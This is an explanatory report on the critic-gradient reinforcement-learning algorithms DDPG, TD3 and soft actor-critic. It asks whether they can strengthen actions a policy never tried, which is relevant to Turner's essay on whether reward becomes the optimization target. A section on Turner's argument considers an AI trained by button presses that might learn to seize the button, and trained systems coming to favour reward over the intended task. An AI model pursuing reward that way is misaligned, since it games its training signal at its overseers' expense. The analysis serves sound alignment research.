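# DDPG, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic: Following a Learned Critic toward Unsampled Actions

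## Two ways to improve a policy from experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and soft actor-critic are reinforcement-learning algorithms for problems where the action is a continuous quantity, such as a force or a steering angle. Each trains an actor, a neural network that maps a situation to an action, and a critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. Unlike many other algorithms with an actor and a critic, these three compute the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action and adjust the actor in the direction that increases the estimate.

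That detail matters to a dispute about AI risk. Some people doubt that reinforcement learning will produce certain dangerous strategies, partly because they assume that training can strengthen only what the system has already tried. That assumption fits REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization), two standard algorithms that reweight past actions. Whether it fits DDPG and its relatives depends on a formula and the data that goes into it, so the definitions come first.

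### A joint and its torque

For example, a robot arm with one motorized joint might have to swing to a target angle. Many times a second, a controller reads the state s (the joint's angle, its speed and the target) and sets the action a, a torque between −2 and 2 newton-metres. After each step it receives a numerical reward r, here the negative of the remaining distance to the target minus a small penalty for effort. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1.

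The policy π is the rule that turns states into torques. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a deterministic policy maps each state to one action, while a stochastic policy maps it to a probability distribution over actions. For the joint, a stochastic policy is usually a network with adjustable weights θ that outputs the mean μ(s) and spread σ(s) of a bell curve over torques.

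The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return after applying torque a in state s and following the policy from then on. It is defined for every torque, including those the policy would never pick. Its average over the policy's choices in state s is the state value V(s). The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better torque a is than the policy's average in that state. The true Q-function of a real robot is unknown, so the algorithms fit an approximation to data. This learned estimate is called the critic.

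### Reweighting the torques that happened

REINFORCE and PPO improve the policy with the score-function gradient. If J is the expected return, then

∇_θ J = E[ ∇_θ log π(a|s) · A(s,a) ],

where the average E runs over the states the policy visits and the torques it draws there. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, write the same identity with Q in place of A. Both versions are correct, because subtracting a quantity that depends only on the state leaves the average unchanged while making the estimate less noisy, as *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) notes. The reason takes one line. For any baseline b(s), the average of b(s)·∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's actions equals b(s) times the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always 1.

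No one can compute the full average, so the algorithm runs the policy, records N pairs of state and torque, and uses

(1/N) · Σᵢ ∇_θ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) · Âᵢ,

where Âᵢ is an estimate of the advantage. Every term carries an index i, and every i stands for an occasion on which the joint applied the torque aᵢ. Suppose the best torque in some state is 1.8 and the policy never drew anything near it. There is no term for 1.8, and the sum would come out exactly the same if 1.8 were the worst torque available.

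For a bell-curve policy, the gradient of the log-probability through the mean is (a − μ)/σ² times ∇_θ μ, as given in MIT lecture slides by Wu (2023). Suppose the mean μ is 0.5 and the spread σ is 0.2. In one sample, the joint applies a = 0.7 and does well, with an advantage of +3. The factor (a − μ)/σ² is 0.2/0.04 = 5, which is multiplied by the advantage, so this sample pushes the mean up with strength 15. In another sample, the joint applies 0.4 and does a little worse than usual, with an advantage of −1. The factor is −2.5, and its product with the negative advantage is positive, so this sample also pushes the mean up, with strength 2.5.

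Score-function methods also make untried actions more likely. In the example, suppose the step moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.55 and leaves the spread unchanged. The probability density at 0.9, a torque nobody applied, then rises by about 60 percent because the whole bell curve shifts. This increase is a side effect of the policy's shape and is not based on any evidence about that torque.

PPO keeps this structure. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the PPO objective as an average over state-action pairs drawn from the policy before the update. Each pair contributes its advantage multiplied by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. At the start of an update, the ratio is 1 and its gradient is ∇ log π, so the first step is a score-function step. Later steps reuse the same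 recorded actions.

A critic-gradient method such as DDPG instead feeds the actor's current torque into the learned Q(s,a), computes the action gradient ∇_a Q(s,a), and changes the actor's weights to move its output in the direction that raises the estimated return. The algorithm can compute this gradient even at a torque the joint has never applied.

### Turner's argument and its revisions

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) draws a conclusion about AI risk from how reward enters such updates. It disputes the common expectation that a very capable system trained this way will end up pursuing reward for its own sake. In one example, a human trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations were about trash. No press has ever followed a plan to get hold of the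 button, so training has not strengthened any such plan.

Turner argues that reinforcement learning's convergence theorems do not show that a real system would take the button, because they assume a kind of exploration that real training does not provide. Under their assumptions, the theorems guarantee an optimal policy, which would take the button. In value iteration, which keeps a table of values for every state, a huge reward on the far side of the world spreads back through the table until the agent sets off to collect it. But an AI that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so real systems will not explore in that way, and they need not explore whatever would be most rewarding.

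Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with helping to form the idea, wrote more bluntly in the comments under the essay that if the agent does not explore in some direction, "there's no gradient in that direction". Turner added that a policy gradient will not find an untried option with a higher reward and then supply an exact gradient toward it. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, agreed that an untried action cannot be reinforced, except as a side effect of the network's generalization, as happened with the torque of 0.9 above. In the rest of this report, "the sampled-behavior argument" refers to the claim that reinforcement learning strengthens only what the policy has done and so will not find strategies the policy never tries.

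The argument is narrower than Turner's essay, whose thesis is about what trained systems come to value. Paul Christiano, another commenter, doubted that incomplete exploration could support that thesis. He argued that unless the reward matches the intended task perfectly, ordinary training already contains cases where the two differ, and a system can learn from those cases to favor reward. His objection may well be right, but it would not affect the premise about sampling, which is the part one can check against an update rule.

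Turner has also revised the essay, mostly by weakening its claims. The original text said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. On November 15, 2022, Turner withdrew this as "not true in general" and substituted the looser statement that reward upweights certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. A later paragraph of the forum version still says that reward reinforces "computations which lead to it". In a note dated September 18, 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, with PPO and REINFORCE as the examples. "Model-free" means that the system does not plan with a learned model of its surroundings. Turner says the choice of algorithm "might matter" for the claim about what agents value, and allows that some algorithm could produce reward optimizers.

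In 2025, Turner conceded a different weak point. He had argued in the essay that there was no more reason to expect an agent early in training to think about obtaining reward than about turning the walls blue. He now accepts that pretraining a language model on text can introduce thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, in which case training may well reinforce them. The policy would then sample the behavior that worries people, so a rule that only sampled behavior gets stronger would offer little comfort.

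The question most relevant to DDPG came from a reader, who asked whether reward becomes the optimization target in Q-learning, where a system estimates the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The 2023 note does not settle this, and its wording fits DDPG and its successors poorly. Taken literally, the note covers DDPG, which is model-free and has "policy gradient" in its name, but DDPG does not use the update that REINFORCE and PPO share. In the discussion, Turner extended the exploration point to DQN, a Q-learning system known for playing video games, arguing that it does not update on experiences it has not had. This is true of the data that trains the critic. But the critic also has a value and a slope at torques that appear nowhere in the data, so Turner's argument leaves open what happens when a second network is trained to increase the critic's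 estimates.

### A critic as baseline and a critic as slope

Wu groups PPO, DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic under "actor-critic", with a warning that definitions vary, but PPO uses its critic differently from the other three. The critic in PPO, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes it, is a learned state value V(s), used to estimate advantages through differences of the form δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. If V(s) is −10, the reward is −1, V(s′) is −8 and γ is 0.99, then δ is +1.08, and the torque that the joint just applied counts as better than expected. Because torque is not an input to V, V cannot be differentiated with respect to the action, and the critic can only set the weight on a torque that has already been applied.

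DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic all differentiate the critic with respect to the action and pass the result back into the actor. This distinguishes them from algorithms whose critic only takes the action as an input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, lists several policy gradients that differ only in what multiplies ∇ log π(a|s): the return in REINFORCE, the estimate Q(s,a) in one kind of actor-critic, and the advantage in another. The critic in the Q(s,a) version could be differentiated with respect to the action, but the algorithm uses only its value at the sampled action.

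An algorithm can differentiate a Q-function whether its data is old or fresh. DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, many of them from older versions of the policy, whereas PPO collects fresh data for each round of updates. Voelcker and colleagues built a method, REPPO, that collects fresh data as PPO does and differentiates a Q-function as soft actor-critic does. They also compared the two kinds of gradient in a small experiment, using each to move Gaussian distributions toward the high values of a two-dimensional test function. The score-function estimates were so noisy that the search could become unstable and fail. Gradients that passed through the function itself, or through a learned model of it, gave much steadier paths, even when the model was deliberately inaccurate. A steady path is therefore no evidence that the actor is moving toward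 actions that are actually better. REPPO limits how far each update can move the policy, because the value estimate "is only accurate on the data covered by the prior policy".

### What "unsampled" can mean

Testing the sampled-behavior argument on these algorithms requires defining which actions the policy never sampled, because "sampled" has at least three meanings that give different answers.

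In the weakest sense, an action is unsampled if the policy never drew that exact action in that exact state. With a continuous torque, this is true of nearly every action the policy takes. The joint has applied 0.70 and 0.71 but never 0.7043, and it will probably never again be at precisely the same angle and speed. An actor that outputs 0.7043 has produced something new only in a trivial sense, and PPO does the same at every step. Showing that DDPG outputs actions absent from its data would prove nothing if they were new only in this sense.

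A more useful meaning is that the action lies outside the sampled support, the region where the data for this state and similar states has appreciable density. If past torques cluster between 0.3 and 0.9, then 1.8 is unsampled in this sense and 0.7043 is not. The sampled-behavior argument has force under this meaning, because worries about AI don't depend on tiny differences in torque. Most results on critic errors also concern actions that are unsampled in this sense. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* defines extrapolation error by reference to actions "not contained in the dataset", which sounds like the weakest meaning, but then explains that the difficulty is in evaluating a policy sufficiently different from the behavior policy, the one that chose the actions in the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) reports that this error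 can make DDPG fail. When trained only on an expert's recorded actions, DDPG did not learn the task, and its value estimates diverged. The warning from Voelcker and colleagues about data that the prior policy covered also concerns density.

The last meaning is geometric and uses the convex hull of a set of actions, which is everything one can reach by averaging them. For a single joint, the hull is the interval from the smallest recorded torque to the largest. Whether an action lies inside the hull does not determine how dense the data is around it. If the data holds torques near −1 and near +1 and nothing between, then 0 is inside the hull but far from any data, while a torque slightly above the largest recorded one is outside the hull but close to plenty of data.

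The hull matters when comparing methods in offline reinforcement learning, where the system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compares two ways of extracting a policy from such data. Weighted behavioral cloning imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value. The paper finds that its actions always stay within the convex hull of the dataset, because with positive weights the best-fitting mean for a given state is a weighted average of the recorded torques. It finds that the alternative, which adds an imitation term to DDPG's update, can move toward actions the critic rates more highly and extrapolate beyond the hull to some degree.

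Score-function methods such as REINFORCE and PPO can also move the policy outside the hull of the sampled actions, without using a critic's slope. In the earlier example, the two sampled torques were 0.7, with an advantage of +3, and 0.4, with an advantage of −1. Repeating the score-function update on just these two samples, with the spread fixed, would bring the mean to (3 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.4)/2 = 0.85, above both, because the negative weight pushes the policy away from 0.4 and past 0.7. In practice, neither method would move the mean that far on one batch, because REINFORCE discards its data after one update and PPO's clipping limits the effect of repeated updates.

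## How the deterministic policy gradient updates an actor

Once a critic has estimated Q(s,a), a program can improve the joint's policy by applying the torque with the highest estimate in each state. This is easy when only a handful of torques are allowed, because the program can evaluate them all. If the torque is continuous, the program has to search for the maximum of a neural network at every control step. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), who introduced DDPG in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, judged this search too slow to be practical with large networks. Restricting each joint to a few torques does not scale either, since an arm with seven joints and three torques per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions.

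The alternative is to take a step uphill on the Q-function instead of searching for its maximum. Hafner and Riedmiller (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in feedback control*, did this with NFQCA, a direct forerunner of DDPG. NFQCA passes a state through a policy network, feeds the resulting action into a Q-network, and propagates the Q-network's derivative with respect to the action back into the policy network's weights. (Their Q-function measures cost, so the steps go downhill.) A trained actor needs one forward pass to choose an action, which is fast enough to control a machine a few thousand times per second, whereas searching the Q-network took several milliseconds per action even for a modest network. Hafner and Riedmiller trace the basic idea to work from 1990.

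Changing the policy changes which states it visits, so it was not obvious that such steps increase the expected return. Some researchers believed that a deterministic policy had no policy gradient, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

### The theorem

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient exists and has a simple form. Let μ_θ(s) be the torque that a deterministic actor with weights θ outputs in state s. Then

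∇_θ J = E_s[ ∇_θ μ_θ(s) · ∇_a Q(s,a) at a = μ_θ(s) ],

where the average runs over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and Q is the true Q-function of the current policy. The second factor is the action gradient, or how much the return changes per extra newton-metre at the torque the actor currently outputs. The first factor is the actor's sensitivity, or how much that torque changes when each weight changes. By the chain rule, their product is the change in return per unit of weight.

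Suppose the actor has a single weight, θ = 0.5, and outputs a torque μ_θ(s) = θe, where e is the remaining angle to the target. In a state with e = 1, it outputs 0.5, where the slope of Q is +4. In a state with e = 2, it outputs 1.0, where the slope is −1. The two states contribute 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × (−1) = −2, so the average is +1, and a step size of 0.01 moves θ to 0.51. The actor uses the same weight in both states, so it cannot follow both slopes. The torque rises to 0.51 in the first state, as it should, but it also rises to 1.02 in the second, where less torque would be better.

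The formula has no term for the change in which states the policy visits. This follows from how θ affects the value of a state, V(s) = Q(s, μ_θ(s)). A change in θ changes the torque now and the value of the next state s′, so ∇_θ V(s) is the product of the two factors above plus γ times the expected ∇_θ V(s′). Expanding ∇_θ V(s′) and the gradients at later states in the same way leaves a sum of products over all the states along the way, which is the average in the theorem.

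The deterministic update also doesn't average over actions, because the actor outputs only one torque per state. It therefore doesn't need the importance weights that score-function methods require when they learn from another policy's data. Those methods have to multiply each recorded torque's term by a probability ratio like the one in PPO.

The recorded states still come from the behavior policy, however, and Silver and colleagues use an approximate gradient for this old data. It averages over the behavior policy's states and drops the term for how Q itself changes with the actor's weights. They justify this approximation by analogy with an earlier argument about stochastic policies. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) adds a term for Q's dependence on the actor's weights by giving the critic a representation of the policy as an extra input and differentiating through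 that input too.

The theorem also requires the reward and the transition probabilities to be continuous and to have continuous derivatives with respect to the action, as stated in the supplement to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*. A bonus that switches on when the arm enters a target zone violates this condition.

### DDPG as an algorithm

DDPG replaces the true Q-function in the theorem with its learned critic and repeats the following steps.

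1. Apply the torque μ_θ(s) plus random noise. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that is correlated over time, which explores better in a machine with momentum.
2. Store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer that holds up to a million of them.
3. Draw a random batch from the buffer, 64 transitions in most of their experiments.
4. For each transition, compute the target y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor.
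5. Adjust the critic to reduce the average of (y − Q(s,a))².
6. Adjust the actor in the direction (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇_θ μ_θ(sᵢ) · ∇_a Q(sᵢ,a), with each slope taken at a = μ_θ(sᵢ).
7. Move the copies' weights 0.1 percent of the way toward those of the current networks.

Step 4 trains the critic toward a target that contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. It needs no importance weight, because the target is valid for whatever torque a the joint applied. But each change to the critic also changes its target, so errors can compound. The slow copies in step 7 limit this. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without them was very poor in many environments. On a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator scores 1, DDPG averaged 0.90 on a running task called cheetah, but −0.01 without the slow copies. DDPG learned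 more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings throughout. TD3 keeps this loop but changes the target and the timing of the actor's updates.

### What the actor step reads from a stored transition

In one transition from the buffer, the joint was in a state with e = 1, applied a torque of 0.7 and received a reward of −1. The slow copies estimate the next state's value as −8, so with γ = 0.99 the target is −1 − 7.92 = −8.92. If the critic estimates Q(s, 0.7) as −9.5, step 5 raises that estimate.

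The actor step then uses only the state from this transition. The algorithm passes the state through the current actor, which has changed since the joint applied 0.7 and may now output 1.1. It computes the critic's slope at 1.1 and uses it to adjust the actor. The formula doesn't include the torque of 0.7, the reward of −1 or the next state, so scrambling all the recorded actions and rewards in the batch between steps 5 and 6 would not change the actor's update.

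In DDPG, sampled rewards therefore affect the actor only by changing the shape of the critic. Raising the critic's estimate at a torque of 0.7 changes its weights, which also changes its value and slope at 1.1. How much they change depends on how the network generalizes, since there is no data at 1.1. Unless the critic happens to be flat, it has a gradient at every torque, even where no nearby torque has been tried, so Pope's remark that without exploration "there's no gradient in that direction" is wrong as a description of this update. Without nearby data, though, there may be little reason to trust the gradient.

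### The same gradient, estimated differently

Silver and colleagues also proved that as the spread σ of a stochastic policy centered on μ_θ(s) shrinks to zero, its ordinary policy gradient converges to the deterministic one.

Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, give a short derivation for bell-curve policies. Write the torque as μ + σw, where w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The score-function gradient is then the average of

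∇_θ μ · Q(s, μ + σw) · w/σ.

For a Gaussian policy with action μ + σw, where w is standard normal noise, the stochastic policy gradient at state s is the average of Q(s, μ + σw) · (w/σ) · ∇_θ μ. For small σ, Q(s, μ + σw) is approximately Q(s, μ) + σw · ∇_a Q(s, μ). The first term contributes nothing to the average because w averages to zero. In the second term, σ cancels and w² averages to 1, which leaves ∇_θ μ · ∇_a Q, the deterministic gradient.

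With exact values, a score-function method with a nearly deterministic policy and a critic-gradient method would move the actor in the same direction. In practice, they estimate the slope differently. Suppose the true value near a torque of 0.5 is Q = −9 + 4(a − 0.5), so the slope is 4, and σ is 0.2. In the score-function method, a draw of 0.7 has a value of −8.2 and w = 1, which gives a slope estimate of −8.2/0.2 = −41. A draw of 0.3 has a value of −9.8 and w = −1, which gives +49. The two estimates average to the correct slope of 4, but each alone is far off. With σ at 0.02, the corresponding estimates are −446 and +454.

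Subtracting a baseline of −9 would fix this example, but real returns are noisy. With σ at 0.02, an error of 1 in a return becomes an error of 50 in the slope. Silver and colleagues note that the variance of the score-function gradient for a bell-curve policy grows as 1/σ². A critic-gradient method avoids this by differentiating the critic once at μ. But if the critic's slope is wrong, drawing more torques from the policy will not average out the error.

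"Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms" (2014) compared the deterministic method with a stochastic actor-critic on a bandit problem, which has no states and only a single choice. Each action was a list of 10, 25 or 50 numbers, and the penalty grew quadratically with the distance from the best list. The deterministic method did far better, and its lead grew with the number of dimensions, to several orders of magnitude at 50. Fixing the spread of the stochastic policy did not close the gap. But a smooth quadratic penalty is about as favorable to following the slope as a problem can be, and on three standard control tasks (mountain car, pendulum and puddle world), the deterministic method was only slightly ahead.

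### When a critic's slope can be trusted

The same paper warns that an update computed with a learned critic need not follow the true gradient or even be an ascent direction. These updates can therefore make the policy worse at every step while the critic's estimate of the policy's value rises.

Silver and colleagues give two conditions that rule this out, and call a critic that meets both compatible with the actor. First, the critic's slope at the actor's torque must be linear in the actor's sensitivities, ∇_a Q_w(s,a) = ∇_θ μ_θ(s)ᵀ w, where w is the critic's weights. Second, w must minimize the mean squared error between the critic's slope and the true slope.

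For the actor μ_θ(s) = θe, the sensitivity is e, so a compatible critic must have slope ew. The true slopes in the earlier example were +4 at e = 1 and −1 at e = 2. The least-squares fit is w = (1 × 4 + 2 × (−1))/(1² + 2²) = 0.4, which makes the critic's slopes 0.4 and 0.8. Both are far from the true slopes, and the second has the wrong sign. The actor's gradient is still (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1, which is the true value, because the least-squares fit makes the errors sum to zero when each is multiplied by its sensitivity. A compatible critic fitted this way therefore gives the right update for one particular actor, even though its slopes may be wrong in every state.

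The paper's standard form for such a critic is

Q_w(s,a) = (a − μ_θ(s))ᵀ ∇_θ μ_θ(s)ᵀ w + V(s),

which is a state value plus a straight line in the action. In the state with e = 1, this line adds 0.4 to the estimated return for every extra newton-metre, without limit. A torque of 1,000 newton-metres would look 400 better than no torque, even though it would wreck the arm. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a critic of this form is not much use for predicting values globally, because its estimates go to infinity for large actions. For choosing the direction of a small step from the current torque, a line is enough.

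"Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms" used a critic of this kind to control a simulated octopus arm with six segments, 20 action variables and 50 state variables. The arm had to hit a target, and all ten training runs reached a good solution. Earlier results are not directly comparable, because they came from work that either reduced the actions to six preset muscle patterns or used a shorter arm. The guarantee did not strictly apply to this experiment. Unbiased samples of the true slope are hard to get, so the experiment used Q-learning to fit w to values, which does not exactly satisfy the second condition.

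DDPG also gives up the compatibility theorem's first condition. The theorem requires linear slopes, which deep neural critics lack, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) point out in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Researchers are still developing compatible critics. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) combines them with second-order updates because plain gradient steps can converge slowly.

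### Training critics for accurate slopes

Without compatibility, a critic with accurate values can still have inaccurate slopes. Saglam and Kalogerias note that a function can match any finite set of values perfectly and still have arbitrary slopes at those points. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000a) to a perfect critic never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10, which can reverse the sign of a true slope of 4.

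D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, tested how well a critic trained in the usual way, on bootstrapped values, predicts the true action gradients. They fixed a randomly initialized actor on a pendulum task, trained only the critic, and computed the true gradients with a differentiable simulator. The critic completely failed to predict them. Methods with such critics nevertheless learn reasonably good policies, which D'Oro and Jaśkowski call surprising.

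One possible explanation is that the actor does not need accurate slopes. D'Oro and Jaśkowski prove that the error in the actor's gradient is at most a constant times the average slope error at the actor's own actions. Because this is only an upper bound, the gradient can still be accurate when the slope errors are large. In the compatible example above, the actor's gradient was exact even though both slopes were wrong, because their errors cancelled. A neural critic's errors need not cancel in this way, and the pendulum test did not measure whether they did.

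The MAGE algorithm trains the critic directly on action gradients. It learns a model of the environment's dynamics, uses it to compute the gradient of the bootstrapping error with respect to the action, and trains the critic to shrink that gradient. Training on gradients alone led to degenerate solutions, so MAGE also penalizes the usual value error. In the pendulum test, its critic learned to predict the action gradient accurately. On standard simulated control tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as the methods it was compared with over the first 100,000 steps, but took about twice as long to train as a comparable method that fits only values. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) had earlier added a separate network to learn the action gradient. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) extends MAGE to environments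 with random outcomes by matching the distribution of action gradients.

More accurate slopes do not always produce better policies. In *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*, Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025) trained critics on both values and slopes, computing the slopes through a differentiable simulator. On a one-dimensional problem with a known solution, this cut a neural critic's mean squared slope error from 0.43 to 0.02. When they added the same training to soft actor-critic on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, early learning was faster and smoother, but the final returns were about the same.

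Saglam and Kalogerias propose a different remedy, which estimates the critic's slope without differentiating the critic or changing how it is trained. They evaluate the critic at the actor's action and at a randomly perturbed action nearby, then divide the difference by the size of the perturbation. In a comparison with TD3 where only the slope estimate differed, their method was significantly better on three of six tasks and level on the other three. Performance got worse with smaller perturbations. This would make sense if the critic's broad trend is more reliable than its fine detail, although Saglam and Kalogerias do not claim that their slopes are more accurate.

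Na and Lee propose a similar update for rewards that change abruptly. Their illustration has one state and a reward of 1 for actions close to 0.5 and 0 for all others. DDPG's learned critic had irregular bumps across the action range and noisy slopes. Even a perfect critic would help DDPG little here, because the true slope is zero almost everywhere. Their algorithm, Soft DDPG, averages the critic's values over randomly perturbed actions. It beat DDPG on six of seven control tasks with discretized rewards but lost on five of the seven with ordinary rewards, in one case scoring 189 to DDPG's 4,276.

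Soft DDPG also shows that an actor can move beyond the actions already tried without using the action gradient. Its actor update multiplies the critic's value at a perturbed action by (a − μ)/σ², the same factor that appears in REINFORCE for a Gaussian policy, so it has the form of a score-function update. But the program draws the perturbed actions only to evaluate the critic, and the joint never has to apply them. The premise of the sampled-behavior argument fails for this update as well, because the weight on each action comes from a critic's estimate rather than an observed result.

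## How soft actor-critic sends the gradient through random actions

DDPG's actor outputs a single torque in each state, and the program adds noise afterwards so that the joint also tries other torques. Soft actor-critic builds the noise into the actor. The network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, the joint applies a torque drawn from that curve, and training adjusts both numbers by differentiating the critic. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the algorithm, describes its gradient as an extension of DDPG's to stochastic policies.

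### A bonus for randomness

If return were all that counted, training would tend to shrink the spread to nothing, because any deviation from the best torque costs reward. Soft actor-critic therefore adds a bonus for entropy, H = −E[log π(a|s)], which is larger for a wider bell curve. Leaving out the discount factor, the objective is

J(π) = E[ Σ_t r_t + α · H(π(·|s_t)) ].

The temperature α sets how much reward a given amount of randomness is worth. The bonus also enters the critic's target, y = r + γ(Q′(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)), where a′ is a fresh draw from the current policy at the next state. States from which the policy can act randomly at little cost therefore get higher values. (In practice the algorithm trains two critics and uses the smaller estimate.)

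For a fixed critic and a single state, the actor's task is to maximize the average of Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s). The best possible distribution is

π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the total probability 1. To see why, solve this equation for Q and substitute it into the average. The result is α log Z(s) minus α times the KL divergence from π to π*, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The actor cannot affect Z(s), so all it can do is reduce the mismatch.

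Suppose the critic rates one torque 1 point above another. With α at 0.5, the better torque has e² ≈ 7.4 times the density of the other under the target. With α at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the critic is a downward parabola whose slope falls by 10 per unit of torque, the target is a bell curve with variance α/10, so its standard deviation is 0.1 when α is 0.1. A neural critic can have several peaks, and a single bell curve can then only approximate the target.

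Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating between evaluating the policy exactly and fitting it exactly to this target converges to the best policy the actor can represent. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and a table of values, so it does not cover neural critics.

### One update with numbers

A program cannot differentiate the output of a random number generator. Reparameterization gets around this by writing the action as

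a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)·ε),

where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Once the program has drawn ε, it is a fixed number, and a is an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ. The tanh function squeezes the action into the range from −1 to 1, which the program multiplies by the motor's limit of 2 newton-metres. The loss for one draw is

L = α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a),

and its gradient flows through a into the critic. For this policy, log π(a|s) equals −ε²/2 − log σ − log(1 − a²) plus a constant. Differentiating with ε held fixed gives a common factor,

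g = (1 − a²) · ∇_a Q(s,a) − 2αa.

The first term is the action gradient multiplied by the derivative of tanh. The second term pushes the torque away from its limits, where squashing would reduce the entropy. A gradient descent step on the loss changes μ in proportion to g, and σ in proportion to ε·g + α/σ.

Take μ = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, and let the critic be the parabola from above with its peak at 0.6. Two opposite draws of the noise give these values:

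| | ε = +1 | ε = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Critic's slope at a | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Push on the mean | +1.0 | +4.9 |
| Push on the spread | +1.5 | −4.4 |

Both draws push the mean up, because the critic's estimate rises with torque at both points. Widening the spread would raise the draw at 0.46, which is above the mean, and lower the draw at 0.10, which is below it, so the first draw pushes the spread up and the second pushes it down. If the critic were a straight line, these two effects would nearly cancel and the entropy term α/σ would widen the spread. Here the critic's slope flattens toward the peak, so the narrowing effect is stronger. The average push is +3.0 on μ and −1.5 on σ, and a step size of 0.01 moves μ to 0.33 and σ to 0.185. Further steps would narrow the spread of the actions to about 0.1, as in the target.

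### Queried actions and executed actions

The program drew these two torques from the current policy at a stored state, computed the critic's slope at each, and discarded them without the motor ever applying either. An action is *executed* if the motor applies it and the program records the result, and *queried* if the program only evaluates the critic there.

Soft actor-critic executes only a small fraction of the actions it samples and uses the rest to query the critic. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), uses one gradient step per control step and batches of 256 stored states. So for each action the robot executes, the algorithm samples 256 actions at the stored states to update the actor and another 256 at the next states to compute the critic's targets.

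The word "sampled" is thus ambiguous. Every queried torque is sampled in the sense that a random number generator drew it from the policy. In Turner's trash example, sampling an action means that the AI does something and a human then presses the button or doesn't. A queried torque has no such outcome. Its effect on the actor depends on the critic, which generalizes from torques the joint applied at other times. If the critic's slope at 0.46 is wrong, nothing in the update reveals the error, and the critic is corrected only if the joint later applies a similar torque.

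In states the joint visits now, queried and executed torques come from the same bell curve, so the actor responds only to slopes at torques it was likely to try anyway. But the buffer also holds much older states, where the current actor may output torques far from any the joint has applied in similar states.

### The same critic without its slope

Soft actor-critic could have used a score-function gradient instead. The program would draw the same torques and multiply each ∇ log π(a|s) by Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s), without differentiating the critic. Haarnoja and colleagues considered this but chose reparameterization because a neural critic is easy to differentiate and the estimate has lower variance.

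The two estimators have the same expected value when the critic is differentiable and the policy adds noise to a mean. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) states this identity and its conditions. The identity follows from integration by parts, which moves the derivative from the policy's density to the critic.

The score-function gradient needs a density that varies smoothly with the actor's weights, but the critic can have jumps or be a lookup table. Reparameterization needs a critic that is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes. In Na and Lee's illustration, the reward is all-or-nothing, so only the score-function gradient makes the rewarded draws more likely.

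Reparameterization doesn't always have the lower variance either. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the estimators on simple functions of a bell-curve variable with mean 1 and spread 1, and finds no universal ranking. For the wave cos(kx) with k = 0.5, the variance of a single-draw estimate of the gradient for the mean is about 0.04 with reparameterization and 0.46 with the score function. With k = 5, which makes the wave ten times as tight, the variances are about 12.5 and 0.5. A critic's shape changes throughout training, so the better estimator can change too. The small ripple that ruined a critic's slopes in the previous section would do far more harm to a reparameterized gradient than to a score-function one.

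An actor can learn from actions that were never executed either by following the critic's slope or by using a score-function update that rates newly sampled actions with the critic. Both methods give the same expected gradient. REINFORCE differs from both because it rates executed actions by the rewards that followed them.

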